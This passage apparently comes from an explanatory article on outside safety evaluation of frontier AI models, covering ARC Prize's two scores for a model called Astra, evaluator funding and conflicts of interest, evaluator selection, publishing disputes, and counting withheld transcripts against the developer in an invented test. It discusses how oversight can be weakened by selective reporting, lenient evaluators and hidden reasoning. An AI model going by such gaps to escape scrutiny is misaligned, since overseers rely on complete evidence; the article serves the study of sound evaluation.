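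Both scores are correct. ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare models under the same conditions and the adapter to see what a model can do with its maker's own tools, and it now publishes both scores. In a test of dangerous abilities, the higher score would usually matter more, because an attacker can use whatever software works best. If a developer had set a danger threshold at 80% and reported only the standard harness score, it would have made the wrong decision even though the score was accurate.

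The record of the higher score is also less complete, because ARC Prize can't see the hidden reasoning that the adapter preserves. An outsider who wanted to know how Astra solved a game would be unable to read everything that was available to the model.

The Next Web reported that ARC Prize also disagreed with OpenAI's broader conclusion about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which ARC Prize defines as the ability to learn any human skill as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize called Astra's results a major milestone but pointed out that the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most of the real world.

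### Who pays, who chooses and who may disagree

ARC Prize could publish the lower score because it had its own test and website. Many evaluators are in a weaker position. According to Brundage and colleagues, philanthropists and the AI companies themselves provide most of the money for outside assessments.

A contract can forbid payment that depends on the result, and Illinois will forbid it for its statutory audits. An evaluator may still soften its findings because it hopes for another contract or early access to the next model. Brundage and colleagues give the example of Arthur Andersen, which received $25 million from the energy company Enron for auditing and $27 million for consulting before Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal. An AI evaluator that helped a developer design its safeguards and then tested them would have the same conflict of interest.

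Other industries often treat an auditor's independence as doubtful if one client provides more than 10% or 15% of its fees. AI evaluators would find that limit hard to meet because there are few frontier developers. Their funding could instead come from insurers, a levy on the industry, a fund run by a regulator or businesses that rely on the models. Insurers have a direct reason to want accurate results, since they lose money if they underestimate a risk. Brundage and colleagues don't recommend any one of these sources because there is little evidence about how well each works, but for AAL-3 they would require someone other than the audited company to pay.

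Changing who pays helps less if the developer still chooses the evaluator, because the developer can look for a lenient one. Standard contract terms would make this harder, and the AI Evaluator Forum, a group that includes METR and Transluce, has published a first set. A regulator could also assign evaluators from an approved list, but the list would be short. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide work full-time on outside safety evaluations of frontier models. Many experts also own shares in AI companies. Brundage and colleagues propose barring lead auditors from holding shares in a company they audit and letting other specialists take part if they disclose their shares.

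Readers benefit from this independence only if outside reviewers can publish their disagreements. Under their terms with OpenAI, METR and Redwood could not disclose what the company had redacted. Brundage and colleagues propose letting a company correct factual errors and add its response to the audit report, while the auditor keeps control of the conclusions. Unresolved disputes would go to an independent process such as arbitration.

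They would also have auditors draw an unfavorable conclusion when a company withholds evidence without a good reason. In the invented test, if an outsider asked for 36 of the 140 failures and the developer refused to share five, the outsider could count those five as successes. That would raise the score to 32.5%, and the safety claim would still hold. If the developer refused to share ten, the score would reach the 35% threshold, and the developer would have to hand over the transcripts or add the safeguards.
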